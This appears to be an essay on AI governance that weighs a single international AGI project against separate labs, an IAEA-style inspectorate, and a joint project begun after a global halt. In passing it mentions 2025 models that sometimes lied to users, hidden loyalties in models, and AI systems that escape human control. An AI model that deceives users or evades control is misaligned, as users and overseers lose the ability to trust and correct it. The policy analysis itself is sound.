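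A shared project would partly answer that question, because partner governments could object and might hold part of the weights or the computing power. But they would not replace rival labs, since a Japanese minister, for example, can vote against a deployment but is unlikely to notice a hidden loyalty. Hadshar and Davidson also think that merging labs from several countries would do more to reduce racing, because no single government can regulate companies across borders, but would concentrate more power.

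Critics of the argument mostly think loss of control over AI is more likely or more important than Hadshar and Davidson do. They put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI (AI whose aims conflict with what people want) below 10%, and acknowledge that a higher figure could change their conclusion. One objection is that each attempt to build AGI carries a separate risk. If every attempt had a 5% chance of producing a system that humans could not control, three independent projects would have a 14% chance of producing at least one, and six would have a 26% chance. On this view, a safe system from one project does little to help if another project builds a dangerous one, because destroying is easier than defending.

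Supporters of separate projects reply that one responsible lab could help everybody. It might find a reliable way to control AI and share the method, or produce evidence of danger that persuades governments to act. A dangerous system might also do less harm among several strong, well-behaved ones than as the only AGI. Critics doubt that a company would give its rivals such valuable knowledge. They also point out that when companies released models in 2025 that sometimes lied to users, many customers kept using them because they were so capable. At least one supporter of separate projects accepted that this weakened the case for relying on customers, and guessed that two projects would be better than one or six.

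However, a single project can gamble more often than several companies. If it trained a new model every six months, it would gamble twice a year, whereas three companies under strict regulation might train nothing dangerous for years. The number of gambles depends on who can block the next training run. Hadshar and Davidson think the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement matters much more than which arrangement is chosen.

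### A project that only trains models

The debate produced a compromise that would keep one developer but limit what it does. A single project would do the pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, and test the models for catastrophic risks. Several private companies, perhaps more than five, would then adapt the models for particular uses and compete to sell the resulting products. The project could do only the further training it needed for its own research and safety tests, and could not sell to the public.

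This would stop the project from charging monopoly prices or spending its profits on lobbying. Western companies would no longer race to pre-train larger models, but their engineers would still work with models close to the frontier. The companies would therefore have the skill and a commercial reason to report a fault, which would restore some of the outside scrutiny that a merger removes.

The boundary between the project and the companies would be hard to enforce. Much of what frontier models can do now comes from reinforcement learning, which follows pre-training. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 mainly concerned reinforcement learning. A company could receive a model that had passed every test and then train it to carry out cyberattacks or AI research. The project would have to act as a regulator as well as a developer, either by repeating its tests after each company's changes or by letting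 companies train the models only on the project's own computers, where it could monitor the training.

The limit would also fail to prevent the most dangerous use. To study AI systems that do AI research, the project would need to build some, and its staff could use them before any company had access to them. The checkpoint that scored 58 percent would be inside the project instead of at a company. The proposal therefore does more to prevent commercial and political abuse than to enforce a rule on internal deployment.

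### Build an inspectorate before a laboratory

Some advocates of AI regulation see a joint laboratory as a distraction. They want governments to agree first on red lines (abilities or activities that nobody may pursue) and then to set up an agency like the IAEA to verify that companies and countries comply. They believe the main obstacle to safety is a lack of enforcement and political will, which another research centre would not provide.

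They argue that combining OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind might improve safety but would be difficult in practice, because the companies' leaders are fierce rivals and would probably resist. Governments could more easily fund a new laboratory, probably in Europe. It might remain two or three generations behind the leading companies, so it could not restrain them and would add another competitor. An inspectorate can be useful without building models as advanced as theirs.

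It also has more support now. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) lists the leaders of Australia, Canada and Germany among the signatories of September's call for mandatory testing and a possible UN body. All three countries would be founders of MacAskill's project. But the list did not include Britain, France, the United States or China, so support was weakest among the countries such a body would most need to inspect.

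In September OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were developing a self-regulatory body for AI, an idea from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). It would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that can fine American brokers or bar them from the industry, under the supervision of a government agency. If the AI body had no such supervisor, the companies would be left to judge one another.

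Supporters of an inspectorate often cite the ozone treaties. Governments signed the Vienna Convention in 1985 without binding limits on harmful chemicals, then agreed on limits in the Montreal Protocol two years later. Finke doubts that limits on AI can wait in this way, because AI development is much faster than the loss of ozone was. Finke would impose limits at once and work out later when to relax them. Inspections can also take a long time to set up, as the IAEA took more than a decade to settle its model for comprehensive inspections.

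An inspectorate such as Belfield's International AI Agency would be useful whether or not governments set up a joint laboratory. It could check separate companies now and a shared project later, and its staff would gain experience before a project's owners had any reason to want lenient inspectors. If governments founded the laboratory first, it would still need outside inspectors, and would have to find them while its first models were training.

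### A joint project after a halt

Another group would stop frontier development everywhere first. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* argues for an outright ban, on the grounds that nobody has a technical method for controlling AI far more intelligent than people. A ban need not lead to a joint project, but Scher and colleagues, whose draft treaty would restrict training worldwide, include a cautious, globally monitored project among the conditions for ending the restrictions.

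Finke's paper examines that idea alongside other ways of relaxing limits on AI. It assumes that the NATO countries and China have agreed to cap the computing power used in training. Companies that say they would like to slow down could then work in one project and decide together how much effort to put into safety. Everyone outside the project would remain under the original limits, so it would begin without rivals at the frontier. Most other designs are meant to reach that position later, by persuasion or by getting far ahead.

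This order would make enforcement easier. Inspectors would already be monitoring data centres, so the project would not have to build a monitoring system while training its first model. Large runs would be illegal by default, and no company would have an unfinished run to protect.

Finke nevertheless warns that the project could become powerful compared with any single state that signed the agreement. Creating such a body would be an unusual goal for any government, so the condition might never be met. The project could also become hard to control. If a contractor lab broke a rule, a country such as Germany or Canada might have to discipline an organisation with far better AI than the country had. Finke adds that if a particular country had to join before the limits could end, that country could keep the limits in place for everyone by staying out.

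Finke rates the creation of a global project as easy to verify but only moderately accurate as a sign that the danger has fallen. The project would also preserve little national sovereignty and has little precedent. The verification rating seems generous. Governments could easily confirm that a project existed, but they would find it much harder to agree that it was being cautious. To judge that, they would need the same tests, logs and interviews as for any other project.

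The paper instead recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits, and these would have to address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the governments could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. An extension would also need their agreement, so one impatient government could apparently let the limits expire. A government could also leave earlier, on four months' notice, if extraordinary events justified it. Both rules protect sovereignty, but they would weaken the main advantage of starting with a halt, which is that work waits until the members agree.

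### Where these views part

Much of the disagreement depends on how hard members would race outsiders. MacAskill hopes a shared project would use its lead to slow down, while Hadshar and Davidson fear that its founders would feel bound to stay ahead. The Manhattan Project supports the second view. By late 1944 American investigators had found that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, and Joseph Rotblat, a physicist on the British team, left soon afterwards. The others carried on, although fear of a German bomb had been the original reason for the work. This shows that a project may not slow down after losing a rival if its leaders have other reasons to finish. The US was still at war with Japan, however, so the case does not show that a project would race in peacetime.

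Leaders may also race against a rival that is further behind than they think. Belfield describes how secrecy encouraged the American panics over a "bomber gap" and a "missile gap" in the Cold War. He thinks a joint project could calm such fears among its rivals, because it would have to tell its members when a training run was starting and how large it was. It could then show rivals some of that information, along with redacted safety assessments. This is plausible but untested, and it would do little to calm a rival that feared the finished model itself more than the secrecy around it.

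How much partners help enforce safety standards depends on whether they would use their vetoes. Britain never used its veto over the atomic bomb, and Intelsat's members made most decisions unanimously. But allies sometimes refuse. In March 2003 France said it would vote against a UN resolution authorising war in Iraq, whatever the circumstances. The United States and Britain withdrew the resolution and invaded anyway. Similarly, an ally in an AGI project may well object to a decision it considers reckless, but its objection will stop the work only if the host needs something from that ally.

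The dispute over Fable 5 suggests that some allies now have little to offer. Leicht argues that foreign governments that protested the order or tried to negotiate wrongly assumed it was aimed at them. In a shared project, partners would at least supply money, staff and data centres, so officials in Washington would have more reason to consider them. We can only guess whether that would be enough during a race with China, since none of the historical cases involved a partner that blocked something the United States thought essential to its survival.

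The choice between a shared project and separate labs depends most on whether governments can regulate companies from outside. The United States has a poor record on binding rules. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the only binding federal rule written specifically for frontier AI was a 2023 executive order that made companies report training runs above 10²⁶ operations and share their safety test results. The order didn't require companies to run any particular test, and the government revoked it in January 2025. Persuasion notes that the newer federal reviews before deployment are voluntary.

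The same government shut down Fable 5 within hours, so it can stop a company when it wants to, but it has no stable rule from which companies can know in advance what will lead to a halt. Leicht describes American AI policy as volatile, with officials acting on immediate and domestic concerns. The companies now want something more predictable. On 1 December OpenAI called for limits on how powerful superintelligent AI may become, while Anthropic asked for safety measures to set the pace of frontier development, according to Euronews' *OpenAI and Anthropic call for limits on super intelligent AI* (2026). These statements make outside regulation look more achievable than it did in 2024, but they are not binding.

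A shared project would usually depend on the US government to host it, vet its staff and enforce its contracts. If that government could not write and keep a rule for companies, this might not be a good reason to prefer a shared project, even one in which it owned the models and had a contractual right to see them. The Forethought note by Hadshar and Davidson makes this point about American projects generally. Good versions of one project and of several companies would both need the US government to do its job well, so probably either both are likely or neither is. Partners could compensate for a careless host only if they had powers that it could not easily take away.
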